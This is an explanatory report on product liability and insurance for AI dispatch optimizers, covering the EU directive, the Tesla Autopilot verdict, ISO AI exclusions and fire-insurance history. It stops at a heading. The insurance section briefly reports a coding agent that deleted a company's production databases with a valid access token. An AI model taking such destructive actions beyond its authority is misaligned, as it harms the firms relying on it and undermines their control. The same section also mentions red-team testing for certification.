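The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product, and its preamble includes software that customers use over the internet. The directive covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Liability is strict, so the injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that anyone was careless.

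A delivery company that writes its own dispatch software counts as the manufacturer, because the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company that buys the software normally doesn't, but it could become one by substantially modifying the product outside the developer's control. In most cases, that means making a change that the developer's risk assessment didn't foresee and that increases the danger. Choosing 12 minutes from a menu the developer supplied probably wouldn't qualify, but disabling the developer's speed limit might. A company that only uses bought software can still be liable for negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make such claims easier, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

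A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the product's foreseeable use and how any ability to keep learning affects it. A better product on the market, such as a rival's safer planner, isn't enough by itself to prove a defect. A safer setting in the same planner is a different kind of evidence because it bears on how safe that product could have been.

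Several presumptions help the injured person, and the company can try to rebut each one. A court presumes a defect if the company fails to hand over relevant evidence it was required to disclose, or if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

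An American case illustrates how much the presumptions could matter. According to Insurance Journal (2026), a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim that a faulty Tesla touchscreen caused a crash, because the driver had offered no expert testimony on complex software. Under the directive, such a claimant would still have to make her claim plausible, but she would have a way to obtain the company's evidence.

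The directive also treats shared blame differently from many American states. If a rider runs a red light and a defective deadline contributed to the crash, the rider's fault doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the pedestrian, though the manufacturer may be able to recover part of the money from others afterwards. The pedestrian's own carelessness can reduce the award. The directive provides only for compensation, so claims under it carry no equivalent of American punitive damages.

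Each member state has to pass its own law to put the directive into effect, and most were running late. About two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, 12 other states had started, and 13, including France and Spain, had reported no significant progress, according to the law firm Eversheds Sutherland's article *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

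The national versions also vary, although the directive is supposed to make them uniform. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the complexity presumption, which makes the presumption easier to use. An optimizer already in service stays under the old rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, another law firm's commentary, warns that a substantial modification or update may bring it under the new ones. A company that regularly retrains its dispatch system should therefore expect to come under the new rules before long.

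### Domino's and the 30-minute guarantee

Domino's once promised to deliver pizzas within 30 minutes. Late pizzas were originally free, and from the mid-1980s customers got $3 off instead. The guarantee was an operating target with a penalty attached, much like a dispatch system that docks riders for late deliveries. Critics said the guarantee caused accidents, which the company denied. Domino's reportedly paid $2.8 million to settle with the family of an Indiana woman killed in a collision with one of its drivers.

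In 1989, a Domino's driver ran a red light and hit Jean Kinder's car. A St. Louis jury awarded her $750,000 in compensation and $78 million in punitive damages in December 1993. Domino's dropped its 30-minute delivery guarantee within days, citing a public perception of reckless driving. Kinder later accepted a reported $15 million. In 2007, the company adopted the slogan "You Got 30 Minutes", but it promised nothing if the pizza was late.

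The punitive award in the Kinder verdict against Domino's was 104 times the compensation. The Supreme Court ruled in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times compensation would be constitutional, so a company using the Kinder verdict to estimate its exposure today should assume a far smaller sum. The case is also little help in estimating how many crashes the guarantee caused, because Domino's dropped it in response to the verdict and the publicity, without anyone having to establish how much faster its drivers had been going.

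### *Benavides v. Tesla*

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerns an automated system whose limits its maker could have tightened. In April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered within the lane and controlled the speed, but it needed an attentive driver. McGee used the accelerator to drive at 62 miles per hour, dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

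The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have designed Autopilot more conservatively. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* describes their two main theories, that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and that it did too little to make them pay attention. The car switched Autopilot off after a driver ignored enough warnings, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. One expert said a longer suspension would have prevented the crash.

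Tesla had a strong argument on causation. McGee admitted that he wasn't looking, and the plaintiffs' own experts conceded that blocking Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from pressing the accelerator. In August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Hanson Bridgett, a law firm. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million.

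Tesla's liability depended heavily on the victims being outside the car. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that in most states a driver who was 67% at fault would have recovered nothing from Tesla. A bystander bears none of the blame, so a delivery company estimating its liability should count injuries to pedestrians separately from injuries to the people using its system.

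Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial (Fortune, 2025). The judge upheld the $243 million verdict in February 2026, though Tesla argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers" (Stempel, 2026, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*). Tesla claims a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensation (Electrek, 2026), which would reduce the total to about $170 million, still nearly three times the settlement it refused. In November 2026, Tesla was asking a federal appeals court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*), so any estimate based on the case is provisional.

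It's harder to find a design change that the verdict caused. Tesla had already issued a recall in December 2023, after a federal investigation, and still did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads. It has since dropped the Autopilot name and discontinued the product, but Electrek connects those decisions to California's threat to suspend Tesla's sales. The clearest change since the verdict is in how Tesla handles lawsuits. Electrek reports that it has settled one case after another, including one over a pedestrian's death.

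### What the company's own records prove

An injured person who can show that the company knew about a danger has a much stronger case and may be able to ask for punitive damages. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months, and on the day of the crash he had already had one and was one warning away from another. Tesla had recorded this misuse but had not significantly restricted his access.

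Tesla had also received outside warnings. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond to the report. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had put off the fix to keep collecting driving data. The judge let the request for punitive damages go to trial.

An optimizer's dispatch log may contain the plan the system chose, the safer plan it rejected and the difference in cost. A solver's shadow price can show that adding two minutes to every deadline would have cost the company $800 a day. If an accident follows, an injured pedestrian's lawyer can read that figure to the jury. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts use an AI system's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of what the people behind it intended, foresaw and did to prevent harm. Even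 without this framework, lawyers can already ask for the same records under ordinary rules of evidence.

The Hand formula requires weighing cost against safety, but jurors may dislike seeing a company do it. Mock jurors in economist W. Kip Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) tended to punish a company more heavily when it had done a cost-benefit analysis before deciding against a safety improvement. Placing a higher value on human life in the analysis didn't help the company, and seemed to give jurors a higher starting point for the award.

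Avoiding such comparisons or keeping fewer records may not protect a company. An American court can penalize a company that destroys evidence, and a European court can presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence. It is safer for the company to choose a setting it can justify and to record its reasons. A memo showing that the company tested a 16-minute deadline, found that it would cost little and rejected it would be among the most damaging evidence against it.

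### How firms respond to liability

Estimates of avoided liability would be of little use in predicting how firms run their optimizers if firms ignored liability. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021) examines a related question, how innovation in medical devices changed after news of radiation overdoses. In October 2009, regulators disclosed that a Los Angeles hospital had exposed 206 patients to about eight times the intended radiation dose during brain scans, and similar cases soon followed elsewhere. After the news, patents and new product clearances for radiation-based diagnostic devices increased relative to those for other medical devices, and much of the new technology was designed to reduce radiation risk.

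That is good evidence that manufacturers invest in safety when a danger becomes prominent, but weaker evidence about the effect of liability, because the same news brought press coverage, regulatory attention and worried hospitals as well as lawsuits. Galasso and Luo attribute the change to how buyers perceived the risk. A delivery company's customers see only how quickly lunch arrives, so the company would face much less pressure from them.

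*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by the same economists, isolates the effect of liability more directly. Around 1990, a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt after its products failed, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material used in them. DuPont and other suppliers then limited what they sold to makers of permanent implants. New implant patents fell by about a third relative to patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting didn't change significantly. A software developer that earns small fees from each delivery company but risks a verdict like Tesla's may likewise stop selling to them instead of making its optimizer more conservative.

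*Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say* (Kang, 2026) reports that business groups led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce told the court in the Tesla appeal that the verdict could stifle new products. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports that an association of plaintiffs' lawyers replied that liability encourages safer products. The two medical studies suggest that liability can have either effect. Firms that can make a safer product at a reasonable cost have a reason to do so, while suppliers who earn little from a risky use may leave that market.

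Managers may also underestimate the risk. Trout lists optimism, pressure for short-term profits, and having too few assets to pay damages among the reasons that firms take less care than the law would lead a perfectly rational firm to take. Tesla's refusal of the $60 million offer may reflect optimism, but it may also have been a reasonable bet, since earlier cases had gone well for the company.

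### Putting a figure on the avoided liability

The delivery company's estimate below takes its injury rates from the negligence example. The other numbers are assumptions that a real company would replace with figures from its own claims history.

| Per million deliveries | 12 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries | 1 | 0.5 |
| Share leading to a paid claim | 50% | 30% |
| Average payment | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
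| Expected payments | $500,000 | $150,000 |

The slower setting avoids $350,000 in expected payments, or 35 cents per delivery. Fewer injuries account for $250,000 of that. The other $100,000 comes from the company's stronger defence in the accidents that still happen, and that amount depends on the liability rule. A company that took reasonable care should win under negligence, but care is no defence in itself under strict liability. Even then, a more cautious design is less likely to be defective.

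The estimate also depends on the rules for sharing blame. If the company had to pay only 33% of each award, as Tesla did for compensatory damages, it would avoid about $116,000 instead of $350,000. Punitive damages would raise the estimate. If one in every 200 paid claims under the 12-minute setting led to a $50 million punitive award, that would add $125,000 to expected payments per million deliveries. The company can't reliably tell whether the rate is one in 200 or one in 2,000, and the difference changes the estimate by more than $100,000.

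Verdicts reported in newspapers are a poor guide to the average payment, because most claims settle for undisclosed sums or fail, and the failures are rarely reported. The company should start with its own settlements and legal bills, including the cost of defending claims it won, then add a separate estimate for the small chance of a very large award.

### Harms that produce no claim

An estimate of avoided tort liability leaves out harms for which no one can recover compensation. This can happen when an optimizer spreads a loss across many people. A planner that sends hundreds of motorbikes a day down a quiet street may disturb each resident's sleep a little, and a pricing system may overcharge a million customers by 20 cents each. No individual has enough at stake to sue, and each would struggle to prove how much of the loss the optimizer caused. Group lawsuits and regulators can sometimes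 make the company pay, but not regularly enough for it to expect a steady cost.

Purely financial losses are another gap. Courts in most American states reject negligence claims for lost money when no one was hurt and nothing was damaged, except in some special relationships. If the planner keeps sending riders away from a small restaurant, the restaurant loses sales but probably has no tort claim. The European directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not property used only for business. An optimizer that sets prices or work schedules can therefore do serious financial harm while exposing its operator to little tort liability, though competition, employment or consumer law may apply.

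Contracts can also move a loss away from the firm that chose the setting. A software developer may limit its liability to a few months' fees, which leaves the delivery company with the rest. The delivery company may require its contractors to reimburse it for accidents. Such terms usually don't bind a pedestrian who never signed them, and the European directive forbids using a contract to limit what the injured person can recover. But these terms can leave the firm controlling the optimizer with little of the cost, so the saving from a conservative setting goes to whichever firm agreed to pay.

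In most American states, injured employees receive workers' compensation regardless of fault and can't sue their employer for negligence. If a warehouse optimizer sets a pace that injures staff, the employer pays fixed benefits, usually through its insurer, but no jury award for pain and suffering. A milder setting therefore saves the employer far less than it would if it prevented the same number of injuries to pedestrians.

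## Finding out what insurance covers AI today

A $1 million injury claim costs the delivery company much less if an insurer pays most of it. To work out its retained loss, the company has to read its policies. It probably has five or six, and much of their wording is older than AI dispatch.

Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that cover usually depends on the legal nature of the claim, regardless of the technology. If the dispatch system's deadline leads to a collision, the pedestrian has an injury claim. If the same system gives older riders fewer shifts, they may have a discrimination claim, which falls under a separate employment policy.

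### Reading the policies line by line

| Policy | What it normally covers | Example involving an optimizer | Where cover often stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury to outsiders, damage to their property, defamation | A rider on a tight deadline hits a pedestrian | Purely financial losses, injured employees, most company vehicles |
| Motor | Accidents involving insured vehicles | A van driver on a tight deadline hits a cyclist | Contractors' own vehicles, unless the company buys cover for them |
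| Property | Damage to the firm's own buildings and machines | A process optimizer overheats a reactor and starts a fire | Lost income when nothing physical broke |
| Professional liability | Clients' financial losses from faulty services | A planner sends no riders to a restaurant that paid for delivery | Injuries |
| Cyber | Data theft, extortion, some system failures | An AI agent deletes the order records | Injuries, damage done with valid access |
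| Directors' and officers' | Claims that managers misled investors or ran the firm badly | Investors sue because the company overstated its algorithm's safety | The injuries themselves |

A delivery company most needs to know which policy covers a road accident. Standard American general liability forms exclude most accidents in cars and vans that the company or its staff drive, because motor policies cover those. An electric bike can be left uncovered by both policies, since the forms define an "auto" partly as a motor vehicle designed for public roads. The company should ask both insurers to confirm in writing which one covers its bikes. Some states, including California and New York, bar insurers from paying punitive damages for the policyholder's own misconduct, so a company there should count those damages as retained loss whatever its policies say.

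It is harder to tell which policy covers a software failure that causes no physical damage. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) suggests that cyber or property cover may pay when a logistics platform fails and disrupts supplies. Property policies usually pay for lost income only after physical damage, so cyber cover is more likely to pay. But cyber policies tend to be written for attacks by intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes a coding agent that deleted a software company's production databases in nine seconds in April 2026. The agent used a valid access token, so there was no attacker and possibly nothing to trigger a cyber policy.

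According to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that insurers design professional technology cover for firms that supply AI, not firms that use it. The dispatch software's developer may therefore have cover that the delivery company lacks.

A widely quoted chart makes the gaps in AI coverage look larger than they are. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reproduces an analysis that checks 14 AI risks against eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But a cyber policy would rarely cover a road accident even without AI, and a firm needs only one policy to cover each loss. The same analysis lists bodily injury and property damage from AI defects among the risks that insurers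 still cover, under product and general liability.

### Silent AI cover

Silent AI cover is cover for AI losses under an ordinary policy that neither mentions nor excludes them. If the general liability policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer should treat the pedestrian's injury as it would any other. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. CSIS reports that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) gives a similar share for AI agents, which are systems that act on a user's behalf. Aon advises firms on this problem and AIUC sells cover for it, so both benefit from a large figure.

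A policy that doesn't mention AI won't necessarily pay for an AI-related loss. In a Gallagher Re survey, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses. The research organisation RAND found in a 2026 report, summarized by Hindustan Times, that AI losses don't fit neatly into existing insurance categories, which leaves room for disputes over coverage. RAND also said that businesses are adopting AI quickly while the market for insuring it is fragmented, especially in the United States.

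Silent cover also has the weakness that the premium would start out the same whether the company chose 12 or 20 minutes. CSIS reports that Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, concluded in February 2026 that general liability insurers don't model or price AI risks. The premium could rise after an accident through experience rating, which bases the price on the policyholder's own claims, but a small company that has one serious injury every several years gives the insurer few claims to base a price on.

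### The three standard exclusions

Insurers can end the silence by excluding AI. Verisk, a data company, owns the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes the standard forms that most American commercial insurers use. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to attach three optional ISO exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal published Verisk's own paraphrase of them:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover. The last category includes defamation.
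- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury, so a pedestrian's injury claim is unaffected.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from products and completed operations cover, which protects a business against claims over goods it has sold or work it has finished.

CG 35 08 therefore matters more to the software developer than to the delivery company. CG 40 47 is the one that could leave the delivery company paying for a pedestrian's injuries. All three amend general liability forms, so they don't change a motor policy. A company that delivers by van should check whether its motor insurer, or the insurer providing cover above the motor policy's limits, has added its own AI exclusion.

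### Whether an optimizer counts as generative AI

According to Lathrop GPM, a law firm, ISO defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create content or responses, including text, images, audio, video or code. A conventional route solver follows mathematical rules and learns nothing from data, so it should fall outside the definition, as should a run-time filter that checks plans against fixed limits.

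Many dispatch systems also predict travel times with a model trained on past trips, which meets the first half of the definition. The insurer would still have to argue that a predicted time, or the route built on it, is a "response". The newsletter aicentral, in *The coverage gap*, reads the definition as broad enough to include automated decision-making tools. By contrast, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, counted only 3 of the 55 AI threats they catalogued as excluded by the ISO forms. They warn that a literal reading of the wording would exclude many more.

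A quantilizer could fit the definition of generative AI more closely than an ordinary solver does. One way to build a quantilizer is to train a model on last year's plans, let it generate new ones, and choose among the best. An insurer could plausibly call this generative AI because the system is trained on data and creates content, so the company could lose its cover by switching to the milder method. Drawing directly from a stored list of past plans would avoid most of that risk, because no trained model creates anything.

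An exclusion's causal wording also affects how much it excludes. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* quotes CG 40 47 as excluding injury "arising out of, or attributable to," generative AI. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* advises policyholders that such wording is broader than an exclusion of claims "for" a particular loss. If a solver sets the deadline, a language model writes the message telling the rider to hurry, and the rider has a collision, the insurer could argue that the exclusion applies because the collision arose partly from the message. American courts generally read exclusions narrowly and make the insurer prove that one applies, but Insurance Journal reported no leading court decision on the AI exclusions.

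An optimizer that assigns orders and sets deadlines by itself looks more like an agent than a text generator. Verisk's ISO confirmed in July 2026 that it was drafting exclusions for agentic AI, according to CSIS. In October, a Verisk spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company was still considering them, Hindustan Times reports. The delivery company should look for a new form at its next renewal, because an exclusion for agentic AI could apply to its dispatch system much more clearly than CG 40 47 does.

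### Absolute exclusions

Some insurers have written their own, much broader exclusions, the best known of which comes from the American insurer W. R. Berkley. CSIS quotes a Berkley filing that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including products and services that incorporate it. One Berkley form applies to directors' and officers', professional and fiduciary policies (fiduciary cover protects the people who run a firm's benefit plans). Leung and colleagues counted this form as excluding 39 of their 55 threats, and they also list a separate Berkley filing for general liability.

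Wording like that almost certainly applies to a route optimizer if anyone describes it as AI. A milder setting wouldn't help, because the exclusion depends on whether the company used AI, not how it used it. Lathrop GPM reports that absolute exclusions can also apply to claims of inadequate AI governance or training. So a company that carefully documented its 20-minute setting could still lose cover when someone claims it should have chosen 25.

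The word "alleged" would give the injured person's lawyers a reason to avoid mentioning AI. If they blame a hurried rider in the complaint, the insurer may have to pay, but if they blame the algorithm, the insurer can refuse and leave the victim to collect from the company. Lawyers suing a large platform can take that risk, as Winthrop Elliott's did when they blamed the app in the DoorDash case. A victim suing a small company has much more to lose, because the company may be unable to pay without insurance.

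An exclusion can still give a firm a strong reason to be careful, because the firm has to pay the whole loss itself. The exception is a firm that is close to judgment-proof, whose victims may go unpaid.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

Insurers selling standard policies in the United States generally must file their forms with each state's regulator. Bloomberg Law cites a review that found 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and that regulators approved more than 80% of requests.

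These figures don't show how many businesses have lost cover. If the review counted each form in each state separately, 16 insurers that each filed all three ISO forms in all 49 states would account for nearly the whole total. An insurer that files an exclusion also doesn't have to use it. According to aicentral, the insurer AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions. AIG told the Wall Street Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited.

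The count could also miss some exclusions, because specialist insurers in the US surplus lines market usually don't have to file their policy forms. A delivery company that ordinary insurers consider too risky may buy its cover there.

The company can answer this for its own policies by checking the list of forms attached to each one. ISO puts the edition date at the end of the form number, so "CG 40 47 01 26" is the January 2026 edition of CG 40 47. The company should repeat the check at every renewal and also review the definitions and application questions, because Fenwick warns that insurers may use those to narrow AI cover without adding anything labelled as an AI exclusion.

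### Marsh's objection

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, buys cover on behalf of businesses and opposes broad AI exclusions. In October 2026, Nick Studer, the head of its brokerage arm, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and would increase uncertainty and disputes. Hindustan Times reports that Marsh will recommend that clients look elsewhere if an insurer imposes AI exclusions. John Doyle, Marsh's chief executive, also said there had been very little claim activity to date (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

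Studer's main argument, which Saini also reports, is that AI often changes an existing risk and that nobody can separate its contribution from the other causes of a loss. A delivery collision is a good example. Riders hurried long before software set their deadlines, so an AI exclusion would force the insurer and the policyholder to argue about how much of the hurry the algorithm caused.

Lam defends exclusions in Insurance Journal by arguing that underwriters who can't exclude an exposure they haven't priced may refuse to insure the business at all. That worry is reasonable for AI agents that act in ways no insurer has seen before. Studer also accepts, in the letter, that agentic AI and autonomous decision-making create "genuinely novel exposures". Verisk and Marsh both have commercial interests in the dispute, since Verisk sells the forms and Marsh is paid to find cover for clients.

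If Marsh succeeds, the delivery company keeps its cover but gains no new reason to choose the slower setting, because an insurer can offer a policy without an AI exclusion and still not consider the dispatch system. It would be better if the insurer kept the cover and asked how the company runs its optimizer. Underwriters at Beazley, a London-based insurer, have begun to do some of this. According to CSIS, they now ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

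### Policies that cover AI by name

A few firms sell policies that expressly cover AI losses. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial". The best-known products differ in what makes them pay:

| Seller | What triggers payment | Highest reported limit | What the seller examines first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | The AI performs worse than an agreed target | $50 million | The AI's error rate or accuracy |
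| Armilla | The AI underperforms, gives inaccurate output or breaks regulations | $25 million | The AI system, through Armilla's own evaluations |
| AIUC | An AI agent fails | $50 million | The agent, against the AIUC-1 standard |
| Testudo | Someone brings a claim over generative AI during the policy period | Not stated | Data on past AI lawsuits |
| Cowbell | A defined "AI Incident" | Not stated | Not stated |

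Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has sold aiSure since 2018. Leung and colleagues describe it as insurance that backs a performance guarantee the policyholder gives its customers. A dispatch software developer might promise delivery companies that 95% of its time estimates will be accurate to within two minutes, and Munich Re would cover the cost if the software missed that target. The policy wouldn't compensate an injured pedestrian. The software might even meet the target more easily at the 12-minute setting, because riders who run red lights to arrive on time make its estimates accurate.

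Testudo's policy is for businesses using generative AI, so a delivery company with a conventional solver may not need it or qualify for it. Cowbell's is a closer fit. National Law Review reports that from 1 January 2027 Cowbell will offer small and medium-sized American businesses cover for AI agents that exceed their authority, act without required approval or produce unsafe output. The cover can include bodily injury and property damage. But if the company chose a 12-minute deadline, the dispatch system stayed within its authority, and the claim would depend on whether Cowbell accepted the deadline as an unsafe output. A written speed limit would make the claim easier to decide, because any plan that broke it would clearly be a failure.

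Policies that name AI can also have gaps. Bloomberg Law notes that some cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder can't explain. The first condition could give the company a reason to keep its promise of a conservative setting, provided that the policy defined the declared purpose precisely enough to include that setting. For example, if the company described a 20-minute dispatch system to its insurer and then switched to 12 minutes at lunchtime, the insurer might refuse a lunchtime claim.

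A policy's limit for AI claims can also be much lower than its overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million cyber policy that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. Even the $50 million policies would have left most of the $243 million Tesla verdict unpaid. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, argues in its abstract that limits in the billions are possible by 2030 with industry-wide coordination. For now, a delivery company needs its ordinary liability policies to cover serious injuries. EconoFact points out that many AI policies cover risks that existing policies may already include.

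### What AIUC-1 tests

AIUC comes closest to tying cover to how safely an AI system behaves. It first certifies an agent against its own standard, AIUC-1, and then sells the insurance, which Beazley underwrites. The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to Proeve, certification tests a system with thousands of simulated attacks and difficult situations. The first publicly named customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

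*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that small AI vendors need insurance to win contracts with large customers, and have to adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. The contract is worth far more to the vendor than any premium discount, which matches the all-or-nothing part of the break-even test. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, so they have an interest in the argument, and the paper mainly describes software sold to businesses. A restaurant chain could ask its delivery company for AIUC-1 certification in the same way, though it would probably care more about whether the food arrives hot.

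Simulated attacks could show whether someone can trick a dispatch agent into sending riders the wrong way down a street. They wouldn't show whether 12 minutes is too short for riders who follow the rules, unless the testers included the riders' behaviour. Proeve adds that an evaluation isn't independent when the same company also insures the system. An insurer that pays for failures has a reason to test carefully, but AIUC also earns more if more customers pass.

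### Testing the advertised discounts

Kovrr, the software vendor that advertises a discount of up to 20%, argues that better information about AI use supports lower prices. In its advertisement, Kovrr doesn't name an insurer that gives the discount, a policy it applies to or a rate filing that authorizes it, or say whether a typical customer gets 20% or 2%. Until Kovrr or an insurer supplies those details, the delivery company should count the saving as zero.

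Even a real 20% discount might not reduce the company's total cost. Suppose its general liability policy covers AI today without mentioning it. At renewal the insurer adds an exclusion, and the company replaces the lost cover with an AI policy priced at $50,000. With the discount, it pays $40,000 more than it did the year before for the same protection. CSIS cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of corporate insurance buyers said they would pay at least 10% extra for explicit generative AI cover, so sellers have little reason to offer it for less.

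Before relying on an advertised discount, the company should ask which insurer grants it, what evidence the insurer requires and whether switching to a more aggressive setting would cancel it. If the discount applies to a standard policy, the insurer's filed rating plan should contain a rule that permits it, and many states let the public search those filings.

The company may not need an AI discount. In most states, an insurer can adjust a business's general liability premium for features that its standard rates don't account for, such as good management or staff training. The maximum adjustment is often 25% in either direction. An underwriter who accepted that a 20-minute deadline prevents accidents could in this way lower the premium on the policy that would pay for many of those accidents.

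## Learning from fire, boiler and nuclear insurers

An underwriter that charged the delivery company less for choosing a 20-minute deadline would be doing what New England mill owners did in the 1830s, when they began rewarding careful factories with cheaper fire insurance. Boiler insurers began inspecting the machines they covered in the 1860s, and in 1957 insurers started covering nuclear power plants, although there had been almost no accidents to learn from. People who want insurers to help govern AI often cite these industries. The delivery company needs to know how much of the improvement in safety came from the insurers, and whether its dispatch system is enough like a mill, a boiler or a reactor for an insurer to treat it the same way.

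### Fire: mills that insured each other

Zachariah Allen owned a textile mill in Rhode Island at a time when lamp flames and cotton dust often burned such mills down. He added fire doors, a pump and stronger hose, then asked his insurer for a lower premium. The insurer refused, according to FM's *Our history*, a company account. Insurers at the time spread the cost of fires over all the factories they covered, so careful owners helped pay for careless owners' fires.

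In 1835, Allen and other mill owners set up a mutual insurer, meaning one owned by its policyholders. It accepted only factories it considered good risks and returned any premium left at the end of the policy term. Other companies joined it in a group that became Factory Mutual, now FM. Insurers still use the term "highly protected risk" for a site that meets this kind of standard.

The refund alone gave an owner little reason to spend money on safety. If a hundred equal members shared the refund, an owner who prevented a $10,000 fire would get back $100. The entry requirement was a much stronger incentive, because a mill that did not meet the requirement got neither the refund nor the cheaper cover.

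Automatic sprinklers later became the main safeguard. Henry Parmelee, a piano maker in Connecticut, patented an early version in 1874 to protect his own factory. In a common design, a piece of metal in each sprinkler head holds back the water and melts at a set temperature. Only the heads near a fire open, and the water reaches the fire while it is still small. In 1884, C. J. H. Woodbury, an engineer at one of the factory mutuals, tested the competing designs, and the mutuals pressed their members to install sprinklers. American fire statistics suggest that sprinklers help control roughly nine out of ten building fires large enough to set them off.

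Sprinklers are expensive to install but cheap to maintain, and they don't slow a warehouse down. If a system costs $300,000 and lowers the warehouse's fire premium from $80,000 a year to $32,000, it pays for itself in just over six years. After that, the owner saves $48,000 a year, less a little maintenance. By contrast, the delivery company's slower deadline would cost $260,000 every year, at ten cents a delivery and 50,000 deliveries a week. An insurer that covered even half of that would have to keep paying indefinitely.

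FM still does much of its own engineering. According to FM Approvals, its testing arm, the group's test centre in Rhode Island was the first where engineers could burn full-size racks of stored goods, and those tests led to sprinklers still in use. The site now covers 1,600 acres, according to Insurance Journal. FM also publishes standards on topics including sprinklers, water supply and pressure vessels, which it lists in a brochure for other insurers (FM, 2024). An inspector can use the relevant standard to check a warehouse's pipes, its water pressure and the height of its stacked goods.

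In 2022, FM also announced about $300 million in credits to help policyholders protect their sites against climate-related damage. Each credit was worth 5% of the policyholder's premium. That helps with a one-off improvement, such as a flood barrier, but a delivery company with a $200,000 premium would get $10,000, enough to pay for about two weeks of the slower deadline.

Engineers have excellent evidence that sprinklers work, because they can set fire to identical racks with and without them. The number of fires the insurers prevented is harder to estimate. Allen improved his mill before he had an insurer that would reward him, and the mutual then chose owners who shared his views, so its members would have had fewer fires than other mills even if its inspectors had done nothing. Mills also got safer for other reasons, including electric light and better public water supplies. The mutuals'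 clearest contributions were the testing and the entry standard, which gave less careful owners a reason to improve.

Mill owners also had their own property to protect, since a fire destroyed machines and stopped production for months, and insurance rarely covered the full loss. The delivery company's accidents mostly injure other people, so its insurer would have to provide more of the incentive to be careful. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* also credits insurers with funding Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested electrical products, but Trout and colleagues don't separate the laboratory's effect from that of better wiring or building codes.

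### Boilers: a limit on pressure

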